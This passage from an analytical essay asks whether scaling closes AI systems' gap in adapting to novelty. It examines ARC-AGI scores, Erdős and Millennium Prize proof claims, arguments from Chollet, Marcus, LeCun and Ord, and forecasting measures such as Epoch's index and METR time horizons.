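Almost all of the drop comes from removing the procedure. Also removing the name of the method lowers scores by another 2.5 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about two points higher when it chose the method itself, though that difference is small enough to be chance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure.

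This is a useful result about autonomy, but it doesn't measure an adaptation gap. In the terminal tasks, a strategy that used to work stops working, whereas in ASI-Bench the world stays the same and the agent just gets less information. A human scientist given less information would presumably score lower too. The benchmark mainly tests scientific knowledge and the ability to carry out a long project. An agent may have to adapt when its first analysis fails, but the score doesn't distinguish adapting from knowing a good method at the start.

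The average also combines strong systems with weak ones. When given only the goal and data instead of the full procedure, the average system scored 48% lower and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28% lower. The available ASI-Bench results don't include GPT-6 Astra or the other models that did best on ARC-AGI-3.

### Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, ranging from minor puzzles to central questions in their fields. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom turned 68 conjectures from the more important problems into a benchmark for Epoch AI. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about the problems, chose only conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. All of them were open in August 2026, so no model trained before then could have memorised a full solution.

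An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without human guidance and had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

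Astra solved three more problems in additional attempts with larger budgets and different settings. One was the first problem on Bloom's list, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

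It also proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, which says that a network with enough links must contain every branching pattern of a given size. For example, a network of 100 points with more than 100 links must contain every branching pattern of four points. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant.

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Astra made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures and solved none. But it solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, so those two successes weren't luck. The four proofs of the second conjecture also seem to contain three different arguments.

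A proof of an open conjecture may need only known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a clever rearrangement of old ones. Astra could also keep searching until Lean accepted a proof, much as a solver can check a guessed rule against the examples in an ARC puzzle.

The benchmark therefore mainly tests knowledge and search. A system that spends 15 hours on a proof probably learns something from its failed attempts, but the score doesn't measure how much. A failure also doesn't show that the system can't adapt, since most mathematicians would fail too. A model may also find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, particularly if it has to prove standard results missing from the Lean library.

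### Famous conjectures

The most impressive results came from unreleased OpenAI models in autumn 2026. Two of these results concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

| Claim | Announced | What OpenAI or its reviewers published | State of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth fluid motion can break down (Navier–Stokes) | 8 September | Written proof and Lean proof | An outside team found that the two differ, but its leader thinks the Lean proof is sound |
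| Local smoothing conjecture, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture | 26 October | Written proof and Lean proof | Independent review still to come when announced |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | Written proof and Lean proof | Independent review still to come when announced |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Lean proof only | A committee of five physicists accepted it on 10 November |

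A Lean proof is unlikely to contain logical mistakes, but people still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. They also have to understand the argument to learn anything from it. The Navier–Stokes result showed that these can be separate problems.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a solution can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

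*OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reports a dispute over credit between OpenAI and mathematicians who had published Lean proofs of their own. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett) mentions rumours about the proof's origins and says that OpenAI denied all allegations. How much of the proof's argument was already available to the system matters for judging adaptation.

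The scale of the effort suggests that search played a large part. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports the company's figures of 10,000 agents and 88 hours. If every agent worked the whole time, the total is about a century of continuous work by one agent. Such a search may involve a lot of learning from failed attempts, but the result is poor evidence that the agents can learn from little experience.

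The two other completed claims from October build on active research. The local smoothing conjecture concerns how long waves can stay tightly focused. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019 and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025, and OpenAI says its model has now proved both conjectures in every dimension. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can solve certain logic problems much faster than known methods do. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, a Bulgarian news report, says three specialists in the theory of computation will lead the review of the model's claimed disproof. If it holds up, it will undermine the assumptions of hundreds of papers, though it won't automatically provide faster methods for practical problems.

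The Yang–Mills result gives the clearest picture of what a system can achieve by extending existing work. Yang–Mills theory is part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. The prize problem requires proving that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense and that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI's model addressed only existence. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee checked whether the Lean proof, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. The committee had not released the 1,147-page written proof at the time and did not claim to understand it fully.

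The proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that the programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles, and that ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. Completing it is strong evidence of skill and persistence. But if Witten is right, the main ideas already existed, and the model had to carry them through rather than find a new approach. He thinks the mass gap has no comparable starting point, so proving it would be much better evidence that a system can form new ideas when the known ones are not enough.

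## Whether scaling closes the gap

In spring 2026 the leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on nearly every level. Companies change several things at once between models and disclose little about how they train them, so it is hard to show that scaling caused this improvement, or to explain the improvement if scaling can't produce adaptation.

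The sceptical claim is easier to examine as an argument:

1. Benchmark scores rose as AI systems grew.
2. Benchmark scores can rise without any improvement in adaptation.
3. Scores on direct tests of adaptation stay low as systems grow.
4. They stay low because of how the systems are built, which scaling leaves unchanged.
5. So more scaling will not make the systems good at adapting.

The first two premises are sound. Scores did rise with scale, though new designs such as ResNet's helped, and contamination, shortcuts and tuning can all raise a score without making a system more adaptable. A defender of scaling therefore can't cite ImageNet or AIME scores as proof that scaling improves adaptation. But this is no reason to think that it doesn't, so the conclusion depends on the other two premises.

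### Do scores on tests of adaptation stay low?

Scaling up models that answer without long reasoning has raised their ARC scores only slowly. *Deep Learning with Python* compares GPT-2, from 2019, with GPT-4.5, from 2025. Chollet estimates that scale increased roughly 50,000 times between them, while scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% to about 10%. That is about two points for every tenfold increase, and at the same rate a score of 85% would take another 35 tenfold increases. Scores rarely rise in a straight line, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 both scored 0%, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*.

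These scores probably understate how much scaling up pretraining had helped, since Greenblatt scored 43% with GPT-4o by testing many programs instead of taking a single answer.

As a statement about AI systems in general, though, the third premise is now false. Sceptics can point to the near-zero first scores on each new version of ARC-AGI, but these are low partly because ARC Prize builds each version from tasks that current systems fail. As late as July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 "scandalous", given what else it could do. How long the low scores last is more informative. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for five years. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 reached 84.6% in eleven months, and the best on ARC-AGI-3 passed 99% in under six, at least when models could keep their reasoning. Some of this acceleration may only mean that companies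 had started paying attention to ARC.

Vahdati and colleagues defend a version of the premise in their survey of 82 approaches to ARC. They report that every type of system scores one-third to one-half as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, and infer a fundamental limit on their ability to combine rules. Their figures don't quite support this. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by about a quarter, from 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 to 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best models since then have lost only a few points.

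The survey does show that harder puzzles alone don't explain the fall. It cites tests in which individual people averaged about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, close to what LeGris and colleagues' online workers scored on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. The comparison is rough because the two groups took the tests under different conditions, but ARC-AGI-2 seems to have been much harder than ARC-AGI-1 for the AI systems of 2025 and only a little harder for people. Vahdati and colleagues also concede that they can't tell whether larger models score higher because they reason better or because they have seen more ARC material.

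Growth in pretraining alone did little to raise ARC scores up to 2025, which is the only part of the third premise that holds up. Whether scaling raised the scores afterwards depends on what we count as scaling.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The 50,000-fold comparison is the main evidence against the claim that scaling up pretraining closes the gap.

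Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gives the best answer to that evidence. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he says that better pretraining makes all the later steps easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes as it tries ideas and learns from them. If so, testing only the pretrained model will miss much of what pretraining contributes. Similarly, a student who knows more algebra may do no better on the first day of a physics course but still learn faster.

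Some findings from ARC Prize's (2025) analysis of that year's results fit this. ARC Prize reports that refinement loops make a model more reliable only if it already has enough knowledge of the subject. ARC Prize finds this strange, since people can reason about things they know little about.

A company could measure how much pretraining contributes by giving a small and a large pretrained model identical reinforcement learning and testing both on hidden games. Outsiders can't do this with the leading models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

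### Reinforcement learning

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning improved adaptation comes from comparing o1 with the released version of o3. Ord estimates that o3 had about ten times as much of this training. Without direct training on ARC tasks, o3 beat o1's best score on ARC-AGI-1 by 18 points. The two models may differ in other ways OpenAI hasn't described, so reinforcement learning may not account for all 18 points.

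In October 2025, Ord also used the slopes of OpenAI's published graphs of AIME scores to estimate how much more compute such gains take. By his estimate, going from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much test-time compute, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. That works out to about 30 points for each tenfold increase in test-time compute and 15 for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

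Ord argued that scaling up reinforcement learning had looked inexpensive because it started as a tiny part of the cost of training. Suppose pretraining costs 100 and reinforcement learning costs 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of about 9%. But once reinforcement learning also costs 100, a tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Ord thought that xAI had reached roughly this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that the other leading companies weren't far behind.

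Ord's argument about cost is serious, but AIME tests familiar kinds of mathematics, so his slopes may not hold for adaptation. They also apply only if the method stays the same. If developers find a way for models to learn more from each attempt, the same computation will produce larger gains. This may well have happened in 2026, though nobody outside the companies can check.

### Test-time compute

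The evidence on scaling is cleanest for test-time compute, because researchers can vary it without changing the model. Increasing it raised the o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 by 12 points and Astra's Standard-harness score on ARC-AGI-3 by 24 points.

There is a limit to what repeated attempts can do. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, and the system can recognise a correct answer when it finds one, the chance of success in n attempts is

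1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the chance is one in a million, 1,024 attempts raise it to only about 0.1%. Repetition can make an unreliable ability reliable, but it barely helps a model that almost never finds the answer. Longer reasoning is less limited because later steps can build on earlier ones.

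More computation can also be wasted. On one ARC task, ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while the Deep Think version used 138,000 to reach the same answer.

Even this evidence doesn't fully isolate the effect of scale. Extra time helps only if a model can use it, and reasoning models learned to use it through reinforcement learning. Ord thinks learning to use extra time was most of what reinforcement learning achieved.

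### Gains that didn't come from scale

In test-time training, a system updates its weights on the task it is trying to solve. Suppose a puzzle has three demonstration pairs. The system can hide the output of one pair, train to produce it using the other two as examples, and repeat this for each pair. It can create more training examples by rotating the grids and changing their colours. After a few rounds of updates, it attempts the real test input, and it can discard the weight updates before the next puzzle.

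According to *Deep Learning with Python*, every top entry in ARC Prize's 2024 competition used either test-time training or a search through possible solutions. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC, the team that won in 2025, built on the test-time training of an earlier leading team, the ARChitects. Both years' systems were also trained heavily on ARC puzzles beforehand, so the contest scores don't show how much test-time training contributed. It is unlikely to explain the commercial models' scores, since it changes a model's weights for each task, and a company normally serves all its customers with one set of weights.

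Better memory is another source of gains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol playing cd82, the game about painting with a container. No leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. When the software retained Sol's reasoning, Sol completed all six levels. Sol's weights were the same, so neither training nor model size can explain the difference. But Astra scored far higher than Sol when both could keep their reasoning, so memory doesn't explain everything.

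Training data aimed at the test is the hardest source of gains to separate from scaling. If a developer adds thousands of small puzzle games to a model's reinforcement learning, the model gets both more training and practice for ARC-AGI-3. Models also get preparation that nobody intended. As ARC has become famous, more of its puzzles and more discussion of them have appeared on the web, so training on more web text now also means more preparation for the test. Witness gave a reason to suspect such preparation in Opus 5, but the companies don't publish lists of the games they train on.

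The 2026 improvement therefore has at least five plausible causes, and outsiders can estimate the effects of only two, memory and test-time compute. That is too little evidence to conclude either that scale explains the rest of the improvement or that it contributed little.

### What small systems show

Some very small neural networks have scored surprisingly well on ARC. The figures below come from ARC Prize and from *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), Cognizant's account of its own research.

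| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | 76% | 17% |
| Eight Cognizant models together | 600 million | 80% | 22% |

CompressARC has about one eight-hundredth as many parameters as AlexNet and does no training before the test. It starts each puzzle with random weights and adjusts them for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card, looking for the shortest description of that puzzle. If the rule is to reflect every grid, for example, "reflect the input" is a shorter description than a cell-by-cell list of each output, and it also supplies the missing output. CompressARC searches by adjusting the network's weights, without writing rules in words.

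A score of 20% is low, especially on a benchmark where simple search can solve half of the tasks. But the system's only experience of each puzzle is the puzzle itself. In Chollet's terms, it has low skill and close to the minimum experience, though its designers supplied priors by choosing a network suited to coloured grids.

The Tiny Recursive Model stores a draft answer and working notes as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Reusing the same parameters lets a small network do more, much as writing a longer chain of thought lets a reasoning model get more from fixed weights.

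Cognizant's model is a transformer with a vocabulary of 14 tokens, ten for colours and four for grid structure. Each token also carries the row and column of its cell. The researchers had built the model to propose answers for a different method, which worked less well than they hoped. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. That is on the order of 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly a millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

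The 76% is for the public evaluation tasks, which anyone can study. The training data included the demonstration pairs from those tasks and left out only the test outputs, so the model had practised on examples of each rule before the test. Cognizant discloses this, and the method is legitimate, but it is closer to test-time training than to encountering a rule for the first time.

The competition winners are a stronger case because they were tested on private tasks. Chen's winning ARC-AGI-2 system of 2026 ran offline on the competition's hardware. Before winning the ARC-AGI-3 track, Tufa Labs won a mid-season prize there with what ARC Prize calls a small open-source language model that plays the games by writing and running Python code. Case and Danger combined NVARC's neural network with their own program, which uses no neural network, and scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.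 They take this as evidence that the two approaches work better together than alone.

The obvious reply is that these systems are specialists. Cognizant's model can't write a sentence or play an ARC-AGI-3 game. Its developers knew the form of the test and built the system around it, and under Chollet's definition that kind of preparation counts against a score. A competition entry that starts from an open language model also benefits from the computation used to train that model, so a small final system may still depend on a lot of scaling. And Cognizant's model scores less than a quarter as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, while the scores of the leading general models now fall much less.

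I would add a point of logic that both sides tend to miss.

Small systems can show that a high ARC score doesn't require scale, but sceptics need to show that scale isn't enough. The small systems also pose a problem for the sceptics, because Chollet attributes the weakness to fitting curves to data, and most of these systems are neural networks trained that way.

### Do fixed weights prevent adaptation?

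The fourth premise is that the cause lies in how the systems are built. In the best-known version, which builds on Chollet's picture of a language model as a store of programs, making the model bigger only makes the store bigger. *Deep Learning with Python* calls this store a static database because the weights stop changing when training ends.

Fixed weights don't show that a model can only retrieve what it has learned, because its output also depends on the text in front of it, which keeps changing. A reasoning model can write down a guess, test it against the examples and revise it if it fails. Similarly, a computer's processor can run a program written after it was made without any change to the chip. People with severe amnesia, who can't form lasting memories, can still work through an unfamiliar puzzle while they keep it in mind.

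GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the painting game are good evidence on this point. Its weights did not change during play, so whatever it learned about the game must have been in the text.

Sol may have succeeded partly by retrieving what it had learned from practising on similar games. But if it retrieved a general method for working out the rules of unfamiliar games, then retrieving and applying that method is a way of adapting. Chollet himself thinks that new situations are mostly recombinations of a fairly small number of familiar elements, and that intelligence consists in extracting those elements and recombining them efficiently. On this account, a system that relies on familiar elements can still adapt, as long as it can combine them in new ways while it works.

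Chollet doesn't apply the database argument to every language model. He wrote that deep-learning models can't build new programs "on their own", and he treats o3 as a different case because it reasons at length during the test. The distinction is reasonable, but it limits what the fourth premise can support, because that premise describes models that answer at once, which the leading systems no longer do.

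Fixed weights may still be a problem when a model has to retain what it learns. A model that masters a game in one session starts the next without what it learned unless its software saves notes, and notes don't always help, as Epoch AI's board-game experiment showed.

Yuan Cao told Transformer that a trained model can recombine what it has stored but can't produce truly new ideas, because its design and weights are fixed. He said it needs to be joined to a system that manipulates explicit concepts. His company's demonstration was a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When two journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that they thought looked passable, perhaps because scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades. The example doesn't settle whether a language model can invent, and a system can adapt to novelty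 without inventing anything.

Fixed weights are also a poor explanation for why AI systems need so much experience. The same article points out that Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and keeps learning from them, while its author passed her driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice. She also had about sixteen years' experience of seeing and moving around. Waymo's weights do change with experience, so the inefficiency must have another cause, such as the method of learning.

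### Three meanings of "fundamental"

People who call the weakness fundamental may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that today's systems can't adapt, that more of the same training won't fix this, or that no system of this kind could ever adapt.

The first claim is now hard to defend without qualification. The best models learn hidden games quickly. GPT-5.5, which isn't one of them, recovered from about three quarters of the changes made to its computer in one set of tasks. These models may still be poor at recovering when a research plan fails, but the evidence for that comes from two projects.

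The record up to 2025 supports the second claim fairly well if "the same" means pretraining alone. If it also includes reinforcement learning and test-time compute, the evidence points against the claim, though nobody outside the companies knows how much of the improvement came from new methods and how much from practice on similar games.

The third claim needs an argument about language models in general, and the database argument isn't strong enough. A single success would refute a claim of impossibility, so the ARC-AGI-3 scores are strong evidence against the third claim unless practice explains all of them. Whether language models can invent things or retain what they learn is still an open question.

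### What the sceptics hold

Chollet's argument about pretraining depends on the second meaning. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on "true generalization". He compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. In some passages of his textbook he goes further and calls the limits inherent in curve fitting, which is the third meaning, but he has treated the matter as open to evidence. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast*, a commentary on one of his interviews, notes that he doubted scaling would solve ARC but considered the question empirical. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he said that rapid gains on it would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Rapid gains followed, and ARC Prize called them progress but did not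 call Astra AGI. Mike Knoop, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, said that the evidence for AGI was still lacking.

Chollet's position risks crediting every gain to a new idea, in which case no result could count in favour of scaling. Reasoning models did begin with a new idea, but ARC Prize itself credits both the invention of long chains of reasoning and their scaling.

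The case made by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, also depends only on the second meaning. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that pure scaling had failed and that test-time compute probably wouldn't fix this. He allowed that scaling "may be part of the solution", alongside new ideas. His best argument is that reasoning models improve most where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and that much of the real world doesn't allow such checks. ARC puzzles and games don't refute this, because they also give a solver ways to check its guesses. He is right that scaling laws are only observed trends, but those trends could still continue.

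LeCun's view comes closest to requiring the third meaning, though only for language models. His remark that scaling them won't be enough for human-level AI is compatible with the second, but his company is betting on a different design. According to an article in Transformer, the system learns by acting and predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next, leaving out details such as individual words or pixels. A robot using an early version moved objects it had never seen before. The article also gives some evidence for his doubts about language models. Researchers trained a transformer on driving directions in New York until its predictions were almost flawless, but found that its internal map of the city contained impossible routes. Yet an earlier model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello had formed a usable representation of the board. LeCun's target, human-level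 intelligence in the physical world, is also much broader than anything ARC measures.

Sutskever's claim is milder. He says the field has returned to research "just with big computers", which means scale still matters but no longer determines what researchers should do next. That is a version of the second meaning, and he could be right even if language models adapt well.

Ord's argument doesn't depend on any of the three, because it is about price. If scaling could fix a weakness only at a cost no one could afford, the weakness would be permanent in practice, though not fundamental. Cheaper methods would weaken Ord's argument but not LeCun's.

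### The case for scaling

The strongest defence of scaling is based on three tests that critics designed to expose its limits. General-purpose models have now scored above 95% on all of them. Reinforcement learning and test-time compute are general methods that improve with more computation, as Brockman thinks pretraining does. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that such methods usually beat attempts to build in human ideas about thinking. On this view, sceptics keep mistaking the limits of one stage of training for those of the whole approach.

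This makes the sceptical conclusion doubtful, but it doesn't establish the opposite, because either conclusion depends on knowing what caused the gains. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has strong reasons to want scaling to work, told an interviewer that existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation". He put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%.

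## What the record implies for forecasts

Hassabis's 50% is a forecast, and many AI forecasters cite ARC-AGI. Its three versions show how long AI systems took to pass tests they had at first failed. That record is short and can support opposite conclusions.

### How long each version lasted

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about 61 months, from Chollet's paper in November 2019 to the o3 preview in December 2024. The launch dates of the other two versions come from ARC Prize's list of announcements.

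| Version | Launch | Score reached | When | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 87.5% | December 2024 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | 84.6% | February 2026 | 11 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness) | 25 March 2026 | 62.7% | 3 September 2026 | 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness) | 25 March 2026 | 81.2% | November 2026 | just under 8 |

In September, five months after ARC-AGI-3 was released, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with a setup that preserved the model's reasoning. With the Standard harness, the best reported score is still below 85%, the threshold for the grand prize on earlier versions of the benchmark.

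The lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, but that depends on when we start counting. ARC-AGI-1 got far less attention before ARC Prize announced its first competition on 11 June 2024, and it lasted only six months after that. The Decoder mentions that ARC Prize previewed an early version of ARC-AGI-3 in summer 2025, before the launch. Astra scored 62.7% about 13 months after that preview. Counted from these starting dates, the lifetimes are 6, 11 and 13 months, so they are getting longer.

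These dates have problems too. ARC Prize was already reporting a record of 39% ten days after announcing the 2024 competition, so the six months don't start from a score of zero. The preview of ARC-AGI-3 had only a few games. The dates also depend on which models count. Customers never got to use the o3 preview, and no model available to them seems to have passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 until late 2025, about six years after the benchmark's launch.

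### A remaining gap or a faster closing

ARC Prize says that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. On this view, AI must still lack something important, because scores have started near zero on each new version, which shows that people can still invent tasks that they find manageable and AI systems don't. Forecasters could instead give the most weight to how long each version lasted, since developers have closed each gap faster than the last.

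The Algorithmic Bridge presented both readings in July 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. It extrapolated that systems would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, then asked whether scores would fall back to near zero on ARC-AGI-4 and how many more versions could follow.

Both readings can be true, but neither helps much with forecasting. The resets don't show when AI systems will gain the abilities they lack. They also don't show how much is missing, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that current systems fail.

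The lifetimes suggest how long ARC-AGI-4 will last, but three are too few for a reliable estimate. Dividing each lifetime by the one before it gives 11/61 = 0.18 and 7.7/11 = 0.70, if we treat 81.2% as the end of ARC-AGI-3. If the logarithms of such ratios follow a normal distribution, the central estimate for ARC-AGI-4 is just under three months. With only two ratios, however, the 50% prediction interval runs from under one month to about nine, and the 80% interval from two days to more than eight years.

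The scores also measure different things, since the first two versions count solved puzzles and the third scores efficiency. If ARC Prize had counted only finished levels, Astra might have passed 85% in September even with the Standard harness. The measures can change after launch, too. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra appeared. ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test invention, so its lifetime would add a fourth point to the series, but for a different ability.

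Finally, far more people now work on the test. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions to the two 2026 contests, and researchers submitted 708 papers, up from 90 in an earlier competition. AI companies have also had more reason to prepare for each version as the scores have become better known. A shorter lifetime could therefore mean that AI systems adapt better, that more people are working on the test, or both.

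### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters can get a longer record from measures that aren't tied to one test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Not every model has taken every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, that together best fit the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

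A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, because other models were tested on several benchmarks and their scores link them. The scale's units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 at 150.

GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI calculated that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, in the newsletter thezvi, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 173.4 in November 2026, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 169.8. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the top score rose by about 19 points a year, faster than the earlier trend, but two models are weak evidence of an acceleration.

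The formula also suggests why scores on ARC-AGI-3 could rise sharply while the index rose fairly steadily. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.5, a model at 155 on the index should score 0.7% and a model at 166 should score 62%. At 14 points a year, that 11-point gain takes a little over nine months. A jump from under 1% to over 60% therefore doesn't require a sudden change in the underlying ability.

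But the index can't show whether that ability is adaptation. It is based on the assumption that one number per model explains scores on every benchmark, and most benchmarks reward knowledge and practised skill. A model that has learned more chemistry will rise on the index even if it hasn't got better at unfamiliar tasks. The index is also an uncertain guide to ordinary work, since the two models that led it were among the six that failed to meet the employee standard in Hong's tests.

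### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

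METR's estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and reported at least 16 hours. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long.

The growth rate of the time horizon depends on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but more than six months for the whole series since 2019. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic are close to four months. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with seventeenfold at 89 days. METR also estimates, according to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that AI makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times.

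A long time horizon doesn't imply that a system adapts well to novelty. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks but scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games a person can often work out in minutes. A long programming task may consist of familiar steps, while a short game may depend on a rule the player has never seen. METR's figures help predict how much familiar work AI systems can do without help, but they don't measure how well those systems handle unfamiliar work.

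### Predictions based on the novelty argument

Predictions that AI would fail at a particular unfamiliar task have a mixed record. In January 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he thought no text explained it. Language models could answer such questions within about a year. (By then a text did explain it, since his remark had spread across the internet, but models also managed variations on the example.)

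In September 2024, ARC Prize expected systems like o1 to keep struggling with new kinds of reasoning. That looked doubtful three months later, when o3 arrived. Chollet's forecast that December was better. He suggested that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the released version, though a different model, scored about 3%. He was right about o3's limits, but they implied little about how long the benchmark would last, and other models passed it within a year of its launch.

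In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) predicted that refinement loops would push AI reasoning further in 2026 and wrote that AGI still needed new ideas. The prediction about refinement loops seems right, since Faisal credits the 2026 results to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test, and refinement loops use both. The claim about AGI has no deadline, so no result could yet have refuted it.

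Marcus has been more willing to set dates. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring no massive advance and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He was right about GPT-5, which did not appear until August 2025, but whether o1 and the o3 preview counted as a massive advance is a matter of judgment. He also predicted, correctly by most definitions, that AGI would not arrive in 2025.

In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar, but with games much simpler than most commercial ones. Another task is to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. In November 2026, according to thezvi, a team of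 1,000 Claude agents did this for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That proof is famously long, but converting it doesn't show that AI can convert arbitrary proofs.

Marcus could lose on both tasks and still win the bet, because three of the others require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. If AI failed only those three, it would have done seven tasks, too few for Marcus to lose. His win would then be little evidence about whether AI can adapt to novelty.

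### Predictions from believers in scaling

In 2012 the AlexNet team predicted that faster processors and bigger datasets would improve results, and they did, on a scale that few people expected. In June 2024 Greenblatt gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models would do substantially better on ARC, and o1 and o3 did so within six months.
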